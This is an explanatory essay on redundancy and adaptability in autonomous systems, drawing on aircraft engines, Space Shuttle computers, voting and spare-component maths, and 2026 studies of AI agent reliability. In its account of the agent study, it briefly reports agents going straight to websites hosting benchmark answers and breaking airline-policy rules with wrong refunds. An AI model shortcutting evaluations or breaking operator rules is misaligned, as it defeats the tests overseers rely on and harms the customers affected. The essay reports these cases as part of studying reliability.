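# Adaptability and Redundancy in the Reliability of Autonomous Systems

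## Why are skill and experience not enough to make a system reliable?

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Its reliability is the probability that it does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Good parts and long practice raise that probability only up to a point. Reliability also depends on redundancy and adaptability. Redundancy means having more components or methods than a task needs, so that some can fail without the task failing. Adaptability is a system's ability to change its own parameters, structure or behaviour to keep working when conditions change.

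*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) gives the example of a skilled carpenter with years of experience who becomes unreliable when a divorce leads him to drink. He still knows his trade, but nobody can currently depend on him to do the work. Devitt concludes that reliability takes more than skills and experience combined. It also needs "additional features such as the adaptability and redundancy" described earlier in the chapter.

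The carpenter example comes from Devitt's argument about what would make a machine trustworthy. Devitt borrowed a model from the management literature in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Devitt writes this as T = f(C, I) but never specifies f, so the formula shows only that both matter. Integrity is an awkward thing to ask of a machine, and Devitt suggests that it may matter more for the engineers and companies behind a system than for the system itself. Trust in the system would then depend mostly on its competence. Devitt also thinks people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other, so one absurd mistake can end trust in a program that had performed well until then.

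An anonymous reviewer of the chapter objected that the model confuses the causes of competence with signs of it. On the reviewer's view, skills and experience produce competence, while reliability only indicates it, much as exam marks indicate knowledge without adding to it. Devitt replied that reliability is a property of a trustworthy system in its own right, and that listing it separately allows skills, reliability and experience to vary independently, as in the carpenter example. Devitt also granted that the model needs much more work.

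The carpenter example only partly supports this argument. It shows that reliability can collapse while skill and experience stay the same, so reliability cannot simply be their sum. But the reviewer could accept every detail of the story and still say that drink made the man less competent, as the missed jobs showed. Nor does the story show that he was unreliable for lack of adaptability and redundancy, since what he lacks is sobriety. A builder who employed two carpenters would have some redundancy, and the firm might then be reliable even if neither man was, but Devitt does not extend the example this way. The chapter asserts the link between reliability and the two features in a few paragraphs, and it offers no way to measure them or design them into a system. The words "such as" also leave the list of features open, and other writers have listed different ones.

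### Reliability as a number

One point in favour of Devitt's claim is that reliability, unlike trust, has a fairly exact meaning, so engineers can check whether a given feature raises it.

A reliability figure is meaningful only with the number of hours it covers. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2006) reported that one type of Boeing 747 engine had been shutting down in flight 0.0073 times per 1,000 engine hours. If that rate holds steady, a single engine has roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of shutting down during a ten-hour flight, so its reliability for that flight is about 0.99993. Over 10,000 hours, its reliability is about 0.93.

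For some machines, it is natural to measure reliability per task. Devitt imagines a robot that picks peppers and drops one in ten, a reliability of 0.9 per pick. A farmer might accept that, but the same reliability would be unacceptable if the same algorithms ran a robot that lifts children out of a boat. A reliability figure alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is good enough.

Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that follows if nothing stops the error. Devitt's example of a ship's compass fits this scheme, although Devitt does not use it that way. Somebody builds the compass housing with iron nails (the fault), the nails pull the needle off magnetic north (the error), and the sailor lands on the wrong shore (the failure). A sailor who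 checks the bearing against a lighthouse can reach the right shore even with the bad compass. Much redundancy works this way, by keeping faults from becoming failures without removing the faults themselves.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers design a system and claim its reliability. In June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash above the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the aviation industry had considered losing all four engines so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault. The industry's estimate may have been sound for clean air, but it didn't cover flight through ash, which nobody had considered.

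### The dog and the jumbo jet

Devitt illustrates adaptability with a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche to reach a stranded person, though it has never encountered an avalanche. Adaptability in this sense is "a higher order reliability". Because the dog has no record in snow, the handler relies on it to find a way of doing its job when the surroundings change.

Adaptation differs from robustness, which is the ability to keep working under disturbance whether or not the system changes itself. A thick coat makes the dog robust to cold, but the dog adapts when it finds the snow packed hard and changes how it digs.

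Devitt does not address a difficulty with the idea of "higher order reliability". If reliability is a probability under stated conditions, then higher order reliability must be a probability across conditions that nobody has stated. One avalanche gives only one result. To estimate a rate, the handler would need a sample of surprises and would have to argue that the next surprise will resemble those in the sample.

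Devitt illustrates redundancy with examples from aerospace, which are easier to check. The first is that a Boeing 747 needs only one engine to fly and carries four for redundancy. Devitt's source, Downer, writes that a 747 can fly "relatively safely on a single engine" but gives no performance figures.

In February 2005 one engine of a British Airways 747 began to bang and throw out flames just after take-off from Los Angeles, with 370 people aboard. The crew shut it down and, in line with the airline's policy, carried on towards London with three. In its report on the flight, the AAIB explains that Boeing designed the 747, and regulators certified it, to tolerate the loss of a second engine after the first. With one engine gone, a 747 cannot climb as high, by some 5,000 to 8,000 feet, and burns about 8% more fuel at normal cruise speed. With two gone, it loses a good deal more height, and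 the crew may have to switch off the galleys. The investigators treated the loss of a third engine as a matter of probability, which had to be kept extremely low. The American rule for long routes, *§ 121.193 Airplanes* in the eCFR, also covers the loss of two engines but not three. If a route goes more than 90 minutes from a suitable airport, an aircraft such as the 747 must be light enough to reach one after two engines fail together.

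Sometimes two working engines have not been enough to keep a four-engine aircraft flying. A 747 freighter carrying flowers to Miami crashed shortly after leaving Bogotá in July 2008, killing two people on the ground. The Aviation Safety Network gives the official probable cause as the aircraft's inability to maintain flight after two engines lost power, while Flying's *Jumpseat* column reports that three engines failed. One of the failed engines was worn and the airport is at high altitude, so the crash does not show how many engines a 747 generally needs to stay in the air.

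Downer made the single-engine claim when describing the ash flight. According to the travel site The Points Guy, the first engine to restart on that flight slowed the descent considerably, but the aircraft could begin a slow climb only after a second engine came back on partial power. This is not strong evidence, because the engines had just taken in volcanic ash, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

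Devitt's sentence therefore needs correcting. A 747 cruising at a suitable weight can lose two of its four engines and still reach an airport. A light 747 at low altitude might hold its height on one engine, but neither the AAIB's account of the design nor the American rule guarantees this. All four engines do useful work, and their redundancy also has an operating envelope, because the number of engines the aircraft can spare depends on its weight, its height and the stage of the flight.

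Machines wear as they accumulate hours of service. The engine that failed over Los Angeles had run for 24,539 hours without an overhaul or a repair, and the AAIB traced the failure to a compressor casing that had worn too far.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

Devitt's other example is the Space Shuttle, which carried five identical general-purpose computers. Devitt writes that four worked as a redundant set and the fifth did non-critical calculations. This accurately summarizes Devitt's source, Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*. But that paper appeared in January 1976, five years before a Shuttle first went into orbit, and the design later changed.

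During critical stages such as launch and re-entry, all four computers received the same data, ran the same program and sent out the same commands. Each added up its outputs into a check number and sent it to the others. A computer whose number disagreed with the rest was judged to have failed. Each moving surface that steered the craft took commands through four separate channels, so good commands could outweigh a bad one, and a broken computer could send bad commands for some time without harm. Sklaroff held that finding a hardware defect helps maintenance crews, but that in flight a fault matters only once it affects an output. The scheme weakens as computers drop out. When only two remain and they disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the computers must also test themselves.

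At first, these four computers had no backup. NASA's account of the Shuttle's avionics gives two reasons for adding one. A single software error could affect all four computers at once, since they ran the same code, and the tightly synchronised system had become worryingly complex. NASA's engineers therefore gave the fifth computer separately designed and coded software that could continue the ascent or bring the crew home from any point in the mission. NASA's *Data Processing* also describes four machines running the same software during ascent and entry, with a fifth loaded with a backup program.

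Devitt's description therefore fits the 1976 plan but not the Shuttle that flew, at least in the most dangerous parts of a flight. The correction helps Devitt's case, because the fifth computer was a spare that did not share the program run by the other four. Engineers call this diversity, meaning redundancy whose components differ in design so that one cause is less likely to make them all fail.

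The Shuttle also illustrates two terms that designers use for how a system responds to a fault. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state, while a fail-operational system continues its task. Stopping is usually harmless for a warehouse robot, so fail-safe design is enough. A spacecraft halfway to orbit cannot stop harmlessly and must keep flying to reach safety. *Evolution of shuttle avionics redundancy management/fault tolerance* gives the programme's requirement for the avionics as "fail operational/fail safe". In ordinary engineering use, this means the system must keep operating after a first failure and still reach safety after a second.

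### What a claim of reliability has to include

The claim that "a 747 can fly on one engine" could pass from one publication to the next without anyone noticing a problem because it doesn't specify a weight, an altitude or a length of time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

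People can disagree about whether a system has failed. On the British Airways flight of 2005, an engine failed and the aircraft landed at Manchester instead of London after a Mayday call about its fuel, but nobody was hurt. An engine maker, an airline and a passenger with a connection to catch could each define failure differently, and would then calculate different reliabilities from the same flight.

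The question is harder for AI systems because Pan and colleagues count unacceptable conduct as failure even when the result is right. An agent fails if it completes its task using a tool it had no permission to use, and a program fails if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. A program that notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the matter to a person succeeds. This is sensible, but a careless version would reward useless programs, since one that referred every task to a person would never fail. A workable definition has to limit such referrals.

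The envelope for such a system covers its intended users, the inputs it will receive, the tools it depends on, and how far all of these may change or become adversarial. If an evaluator reports a success rate without specifying the envelope, nobody can tell under what conditions that rate applies.

Evidence means testing the whole system, in the form people will use, before release and monitoring it afterwards. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician believes it, and someone does the wrong maintenance on a machine. Each part might have passed if tested separately. Monitoring has to record how much the system is used as well as how often it fails, because ten failures in a hundred hours is a far higher failure rate than ten in a million.

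Test results can also become outdated. When a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, Pan and colleagues want the change recorded and the affected parts retested, because earlier results may no longer hold. This rule is easier to apply to redundancy than to adaptability. A spare engine stays the same from week to week, apart from some wear. But the dog in the avalanche is valuable because it goes beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it, and a system that adapts by changing itself is, to some degree, no longer the system that passed the test. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change that a system makes to itself and keeps as a repair, which gets its own version number and is tested again. That could work for a program that updates overnight, but a robot that has to change its gait halfway through a collapsed building cannot wait for test results.

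## Has growing capability made AI agents more reliable?

Devitt's carpenter lost his reliability while his skill stayed the same. AI agents allow a test of whether reliability grows when skill does. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. Agents suit this test because their skill has grown fast and because an experimenter can give an agent the same task five times under the same conditions.

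*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and found that the models had become far more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers did not use "reliable" quite as engineers do, so how far this finding supports Devitt depends on what the word means.

### Five runs of every task

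Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In tau-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and it passes only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers kept the other 26.

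Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where possible, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. To vary the conditions, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Other programs altered date formats and data field names, or made tool calls fail with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

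From these runs the researchers calculated scores on four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness:** how much of an agent's accuracy survives rewording, reformatting and tool faults.
- **Predictability:** how well the confidence ratings match the results.
- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

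The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### How the consistency score works

Each task's score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The agent's score is the mean over all tasks.

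If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent run of a task, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An operator who needs the job done correctly every weekday would get a week without failures only about three weeks in five. With p = 0.9, the formula gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

Scores from only five runs tend to be higher than that. The same agent will often succeed on all five and score 1, and its expected score is 0.71. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

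Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. For example, one agent might always solve the same 60 tasks out of 100, and another might have a 60% chance of solving each task. The first scores 1 for consistency, while the second scores 0.04 and has only about an 8% chance of solving any given task five times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first because an operator can learn which tasks not to give it. They do not mention that a vote over repeated runs could improve the second agent but not the first, which would still fail the same 40 tasks.

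The formula also gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. On GAIA, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got 12.9% of answers right and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.2% right, yet both scored 0.84 for consistent outcomes. This is partly because an agent with 12.9% accuracy fails on nearly all its runs and so cannot score below 0.55, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score 0. The metric is therefore not fully independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

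An error in the preprint worsened the problem by giving a score of 0 to every task whose five runs did not all agree. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, four readers found the error and the final version corrects it.

### What improved and what did not

Averaged over both sets of tasks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The table shows where the gains came from, using figures for Google's models on GAIA from Princeton's *Provider* page for the company. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a success received a higher confidence rating than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

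| Model and release | Accuracy | Consistent outcomes | Accuracy kept after rewording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

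Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, consistency of outcomes improved from 0.73 to 0.83, but this barely changed the overall score because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. Consistency in the order of the agent's steps also fell, from 0.71 to 0.61. That drop might matter to an auditor but would not matter to a user who only wants the right answer.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. On tau-bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73 for consistent outcomes, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. They did not test this explanation, and with 26 tasks, the gap between the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

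Consistency also depended heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on tau-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. The airline booking system in tau-bench allows few valid actions, whereas an agent searching the open web for GAIA can take many different paths.

Some models became much less accurate when tasks were reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still lost 12%. Some of this loss may come from errors in the rewording. GPT-4o, which reworded the tasks, was instructed to preserve their meaning, but the only filtering the paper describes removed stray formatting and very short texts. A version that omitted a detail would therefore lower the tested model's score.

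Tool faults had little effect on most agents, with 12 of the 15 models on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scoring 0.99 or more for tolerating them. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when instructions are paraphrased. But the fault test was milder than its stated probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that made ten calls would have about a one in five chance of seeing any errors. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can recover from faults.

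Calibration improved, most clearly in Anthropic's models, although nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on tau-bench. Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, its calibration improves as its accuracy rises towards 90%, even though its ratings carry no more information than before. Discrimination, which measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures, matters more to an operator deciding which results to check, and it did not improve noticeably on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57, which is little better than guessing.

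The overall score takes predictability from the Brier score, which combines the two measures. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash got a Brier score of 0.80 on GAIA with 79.2% accuracy. The predictability component, which makes up a third of its overall reliability score, is therefore nearly equal to its accuracy.

Safety improved considerably, but the headline score does not include it. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model followed all the rules in only 36% of its tau-bench tasks, compared with 97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

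### How far the finding reaches

If reliability means the probability of doing the job, as it does to engineers, growing capability has made agents more reliable at these tasks. Accuracy on a single run rose from 17% for the oldest model to 80% for the newest. Rabanser and colleagues measured how steadily an agent behaves whatever its success rate, and that improved much less. Because their score doesn't measure the probability of success, Claude 3 Haiku got 0.69 for reliability while failing about five tasks in six.

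They acknowledge the difference. The engineering definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they argue that agents do not yet have any of these. They offer their metrics as a first step towards such a definition for agents, not a replacement for it. Pan and colleagues also hold that average accuracy measures only capability, but they want reports of how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. That figure is easier to interpret because it is still a probability of doing the job.

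The study also covers only two sets of tasks and tried only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each set. Another scaffold might produce a different profile. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and equal weights is a matter of judgement. On tau-bench, a single task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact formulas for the sampling error in measures of repeated success, which would help readers tell real differences from noise.

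The team also had to fix its GAIA set-up, because some agents went straight to websites that host the answers and others could have opened a file containing them. The final version blocks both routes. Members of the team called the findings tentative in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, their announcement of the preprint.

### Would enough skill settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability should not be treated as a separate quality because consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that knows only one route to a solution may get stuck when something blocks that route. They reply that users can reweight or drop any dimension that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but the overall score then has no fixed meaning, so a buyer would do better to read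 the separate scores.

The other, more serious objection is that enough capability might remove the need to consider reliability separately, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but say that current models are far from it and that researchers keep devising harder tests as models improve. Without perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can still fail in very different ways.

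Newer models have come close to perfect scores on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after its questions had been collected in July 2026. The questions are simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But their average success rate fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

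That drop is smaller than independent failures would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The reported figure is higher because the failures cluster on particular questions, which an operator can plan for. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they tested models without tools, so their figures do not apply directly to agents.

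Other work from 2026 suggests that more capable models do succeed more consistently on repeated attempts. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gave a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three attempts at tracing each fault to its cause. Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once, but the share of cases solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more often on repeated runs, on every benchmark tested except HealthBench. For agents that call software functions, *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) reports that performance dropped by about 10% by the fifth repeat on most benchmarks, whereas in earlier work some models lost almost half their performance by the fourth.

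These results are compatible with the Princeton study, because they measure only repeated success and not the steps, costs and confidence ratings that lowered that study's overall score. They weaken any claim that skill and reliability are unrelated. As a model improves, it nearly always solves tasks it used to solve half the time. Its users then give it harder tasks, which it again solves inconsistently.

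In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading coding models five attempts at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks all five times. The team had chosen tasks that are hard for current models, so low consistency was to be expected. Of the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with only 9 for Opus. A programmer who can check the work and ask again might get more from Opus, while a company that runs its agent unattended might be better off with Astra.

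## How much reliability does a spare component add?

A designer who cannot make a component more reliable can still install more than one. How much this helps depends on how many of the components have to work and on what happens when one fails. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the calculations below assume that components fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. Real components often fail together, so the calculated gains from redundancy are best cases.

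### Series, parallel and majority

Components are in series when the system needs every one of them. The chance that they all work is the product of their separate reliabilities:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A robot with ten parts in series, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Every extra essential part makes the robot less reliable. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) therefore proposed redundancy only as a supplement to good components and a simple design.

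Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system then fails only if they all fail:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Two components that each have a reliability of 0.9 both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the pair has a reliability of 0.99. A third raises it to 0.999.

Many systems fall between these extremes and need at least k of their n components to work. If each component has reliability R, the chance that exactly i of them work is C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i components from n. The system's reliability is the sum of this expression for every i from k to n.

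A cruising 747 is roughly a two-out-of-four system. At the engine shutdown rate quoted earlier, the chance of losing three or more engines independently on a ten-hour flight is about 1.6 in a trillion. In 1982, a 747 lost all four engines to a single cause when it flew into volcanic ash.

When an engine fails, it usually stops producing thrust, and the others keep running. A failed computer may instead keep sending out plausible but wrong numbers, so a second computer helps little unless there is a way to tell which one is correct. Faults of this kind almost grounded a major type of airliner, according to the computer-safety site RVS's summary of a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and colleagues.

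The usual remedy is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies do the same calculation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them share. Lyons and Vanderkulk derived its reliability by adding two cases. All three copies work with probability R³, and exactly one fails with probability 3R²(1 − R). The total is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.9, this comes to 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. If R is 0.99, the chance falls from 1% to 0.03%. Voting therefore helps reliable components most. If R is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, so the two extra copies add no reliability. If R is 0.4, it gives 0.352, which is worse than a single copy.

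Subtracting R from the formula gives the gain from voting, R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is positive only when R is above 0.5. Below 0.5, each copy is wrong more often than right, so the majority is usually wrong too.

If each copy of a component has a reliability of 0.9, a majority vote among five copies tolerates two failures and raises reliability to 0.991. Johnson (2022), in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, notes that power, weight, cost and size usually determine how many copies a designer can include.

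### Why voting suits short missions

Suppose that each unit fails at a constant rate λ, so that its reliability over a time t is e^(−λt) and its mean life is 1/λ. Three running units produce their first failure after 1/(3λ) on average. The two survivors produce the next one after a further 1/(2λ), and that ends the majority. The voted trio's mean life is therefore

1/(3λ) + 1/(2λ) = 5/(6λ)

The trio's mean life is only five-sixths that of one unit, although it has three times the hardware. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, plots the trio's reliability falling below the single unit's in the long term.

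This happens because after the first failure, both remaining units have to keep working, which makes the trio more likely to fail than a single unit. On a short mission, one failure is unlikely and two are much less likely. On a long mission, the trio will probably spend part of its time with only two working units.

The table gives the chance of failure for units with a mean life of 1,000 hours. The last two columns assume that the system always detects a failure and switches over correctly. The last column also assumes that a spare cannot fail while it is off.

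| Mission | One unit | Majority of three | Two running units, either enough | One unit and an unpowered spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 100 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 693 hours | 50% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 1,000 hours | 63% | 69% | 40% | 26% |
| Mean life | 1,000 hours | 833 hours | 1,500 hours | 2,000 hours |

Lyons and Vanderkulk extended voting to longer missions by dividing the computer into many small modules and voting on each one. A computer without redundancy has a reliability of 0.37 over a mission as long as its mean life, and tripling the whole machine lowers this to 0.31. But splitting the machine into 60 equally reliable modules and tripling each one raises the reliability to 0.95, because two failures do harm only if they hit copies of the same module.

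That figure assumes perfect voters. If each voter has a reliability of 0.999, the computer needs 67 modules to reach 0.95. The best possible result is 0.988, with 1,000 modules. Beyond that, failures of the extra voters outweigh their benefit. At the optimum, the voters take up as much equipment as the modules, and the whole computer is about six times its original size, compared with only 3.2 times for the 67-module version.

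### Spares that wait

Instead of voting, a system can run one unit and keep others in reserve. A hot spare runs in step with the working unit and can take over immediately. A cold spare stays off until needed, which saves power but delays the takeover while the spare starts up. Johnson suggests cold spares for satellites, where power is scarce and a brief interruption does little harm. The delay may be unacceptable in a controller for a chemical reaction. NASA describes an experimental spacecraft computer called STAR (for "self-test-and-repair") that kept unpowered spares of its subsystems and switched them in when it found a permanent fault.

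A system with spares must identify which unit has failed. The simplest check is to run two identical units and compare their results, but a disagreement does not show which unit is wrong, as with the Shuttle's last two computers. The check also misses some faults. If both units read the same broken sensor, they produce the same wrong answer. If the comparator itself breaks, it may raise false alarms or, worse, miss every later fault.

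Johnson describes two ways around the deadlock. In a pair-and-a-spare system, two units run side by side, and when they disagree, the system uses each unit's error reports to identify and replace the faulty one. Alternatively, the designer can join units permanently in pairs and discard both members of any pair that disagrees. This discards a working unit each time but avoids having to identify the faulty one.

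### The part that chooses

A voter or a switch is itself a component, and if there is only one, the whole system depends on it. Suppose that three copies and their voter each have a 0.001 chance of failing. Two or more copies fail only about 3 times in a million, but the voter fails 1,000 times in a million. Together they are slightly less reliable than a single copy with no voter.

Switches are vulnerable in the same way. Electronic Design's *redundancy promises high reliability* reports that Courier, an early communications satellite, failed in space when the mechanism that selected between two of its redundant systems broke.

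One remedy is to triple the voters as well. Each copy in the next stage then gets its input from its own voter, so a broken voter corrupts only one copy, and the next vote corrects the error. But the system must eventually produce a single output, such as a bank balance or a rudder position.

Johnson gives an example of a system that combines the outputs of three computers physically. Each computer sends current through its own coil of a transformer, and a motor responds to the sum. If one computer goes wrong and sends the maximum current, the motor starts to drift from its intended position. The other two sense the drift and adjust their currents until they cancel the faulty current. The transformer is still a single component, but it is simple and very reliable.

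Voting can also be difficult when all the units are healthy, because three good sensors seldom give exactly the same reading. A voter that required exact agreement might find no majority. Many control systems therefore use the middle of the three values. If one sensor is wildly wrong, its reading is the highest or the lowest, so the system does not use it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

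The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated voters as no more trustworthy than anything else. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, he imagined a machine made entirely of small majority voters, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each of a voter's three inputs is independently wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

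ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is again the formula for a vote of three, now applied to errors. When ε is small, repeated voting holds the error rate close to ε however many stages the signal passes through. If ε is 8%, the rate settles at about 10%. But if ε is one-sixth or more, the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss.

Voting can therefore stop errors from building up during a long calculation, but it cannot make the output more reliable than the last voter. Von Neumann's rigorous construction requires ε to be below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of components for each extra step in the calculation, so a calculation ten steps deep would need about 59,000 components. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

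Von Neumann kept a single final voter from limiting the machine's reliability by carrying every message on a large bundle of wires instead of one. A message counts as "yes" if nearly all the wires are live and "no" if nearly none are. Between calculations, a restoring stage takes the wires in threes and replaces each with the majority value, which turns a fraction α of wrong wires into about 3α² − 2α³. If 21% of the wires are wrong, three rounds of restoration by perfect voters reduce that to 11%, then 4%, then 0.4%. Even if the voters sometimes err, the machine can reach any reliability below 1, provided that their error rate is low enough and the bundles are large enough.

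The scheme depends on the errors in each voter's inputs being independent. Each restoring voter splits its output into three wires, which are always right or wrong together. If those three wires met again at the next voter, the vote would correct nothing, so von Neumann added a part that scrambles the order of the wires between stages.

### When the switch sometimes fails

For a system with a spare, the important number is coverage, the probability that the system detects a fault and handles it correctly once it occurs. Engineers often estimate it by injecting faults on purpose. Let q be the chance that a unit fails and c the coverage. A working unit with one spare then fails with probability

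q × [(1 − c) + c × q]

The term (1 − c) is the probability that the switchover fails, and c × q is the probability that it succeeds but the spare has also failed.

Suppose q is 0.001. With perfect coverage, the pair fails once in a million missions. If the switch works 99% of the time, the bracket becomes 0.01 + 0.00099, and the pair fails about 11 times in a million, with 10 of those failures caused by a failed switchover.

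Adding a second spare with the same 99% coverage lowers the chance of failure only from 11 in a million to 10. Raising coverage to 99.9% with just one spare lowers it to 2. A designer who already has one spare may therefore do better to spend money on detecting faults than on more spares.

Johnson warns that independent faults and perfect coverage are "very big assumptions to make in almost all applications". Sklaroff reports that the Space Shuttle programme nevertheless required total coverage of flight-critical functions whenever more than two of the redundant computers were running. This requirement was more realistic because the Shuttle's good commands could outweigh a bad one.

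### The Boeing 777's flight computers

The Boeing 777 combines most of these techniques. It was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire primary controls, in which electrical signals rather than cables carry the pilot's commands to most of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Bartley (2001), who worked at Boeing, describes the system in *Boeing B-777*.

Sensors on the Boeing 777's control wheel, column and pedals measure the pilot's inputs. Four actuator control units convert these measurements into digital data and send them over three data buses to three primary flight computers. The computers calculate how far each surface should move and send commands back to the actuator units, which drive the hydraulic actuators. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, writes that triple redundancy in all hardware is central to the design: computing, electrical power,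 hydraulic power and communication paths.

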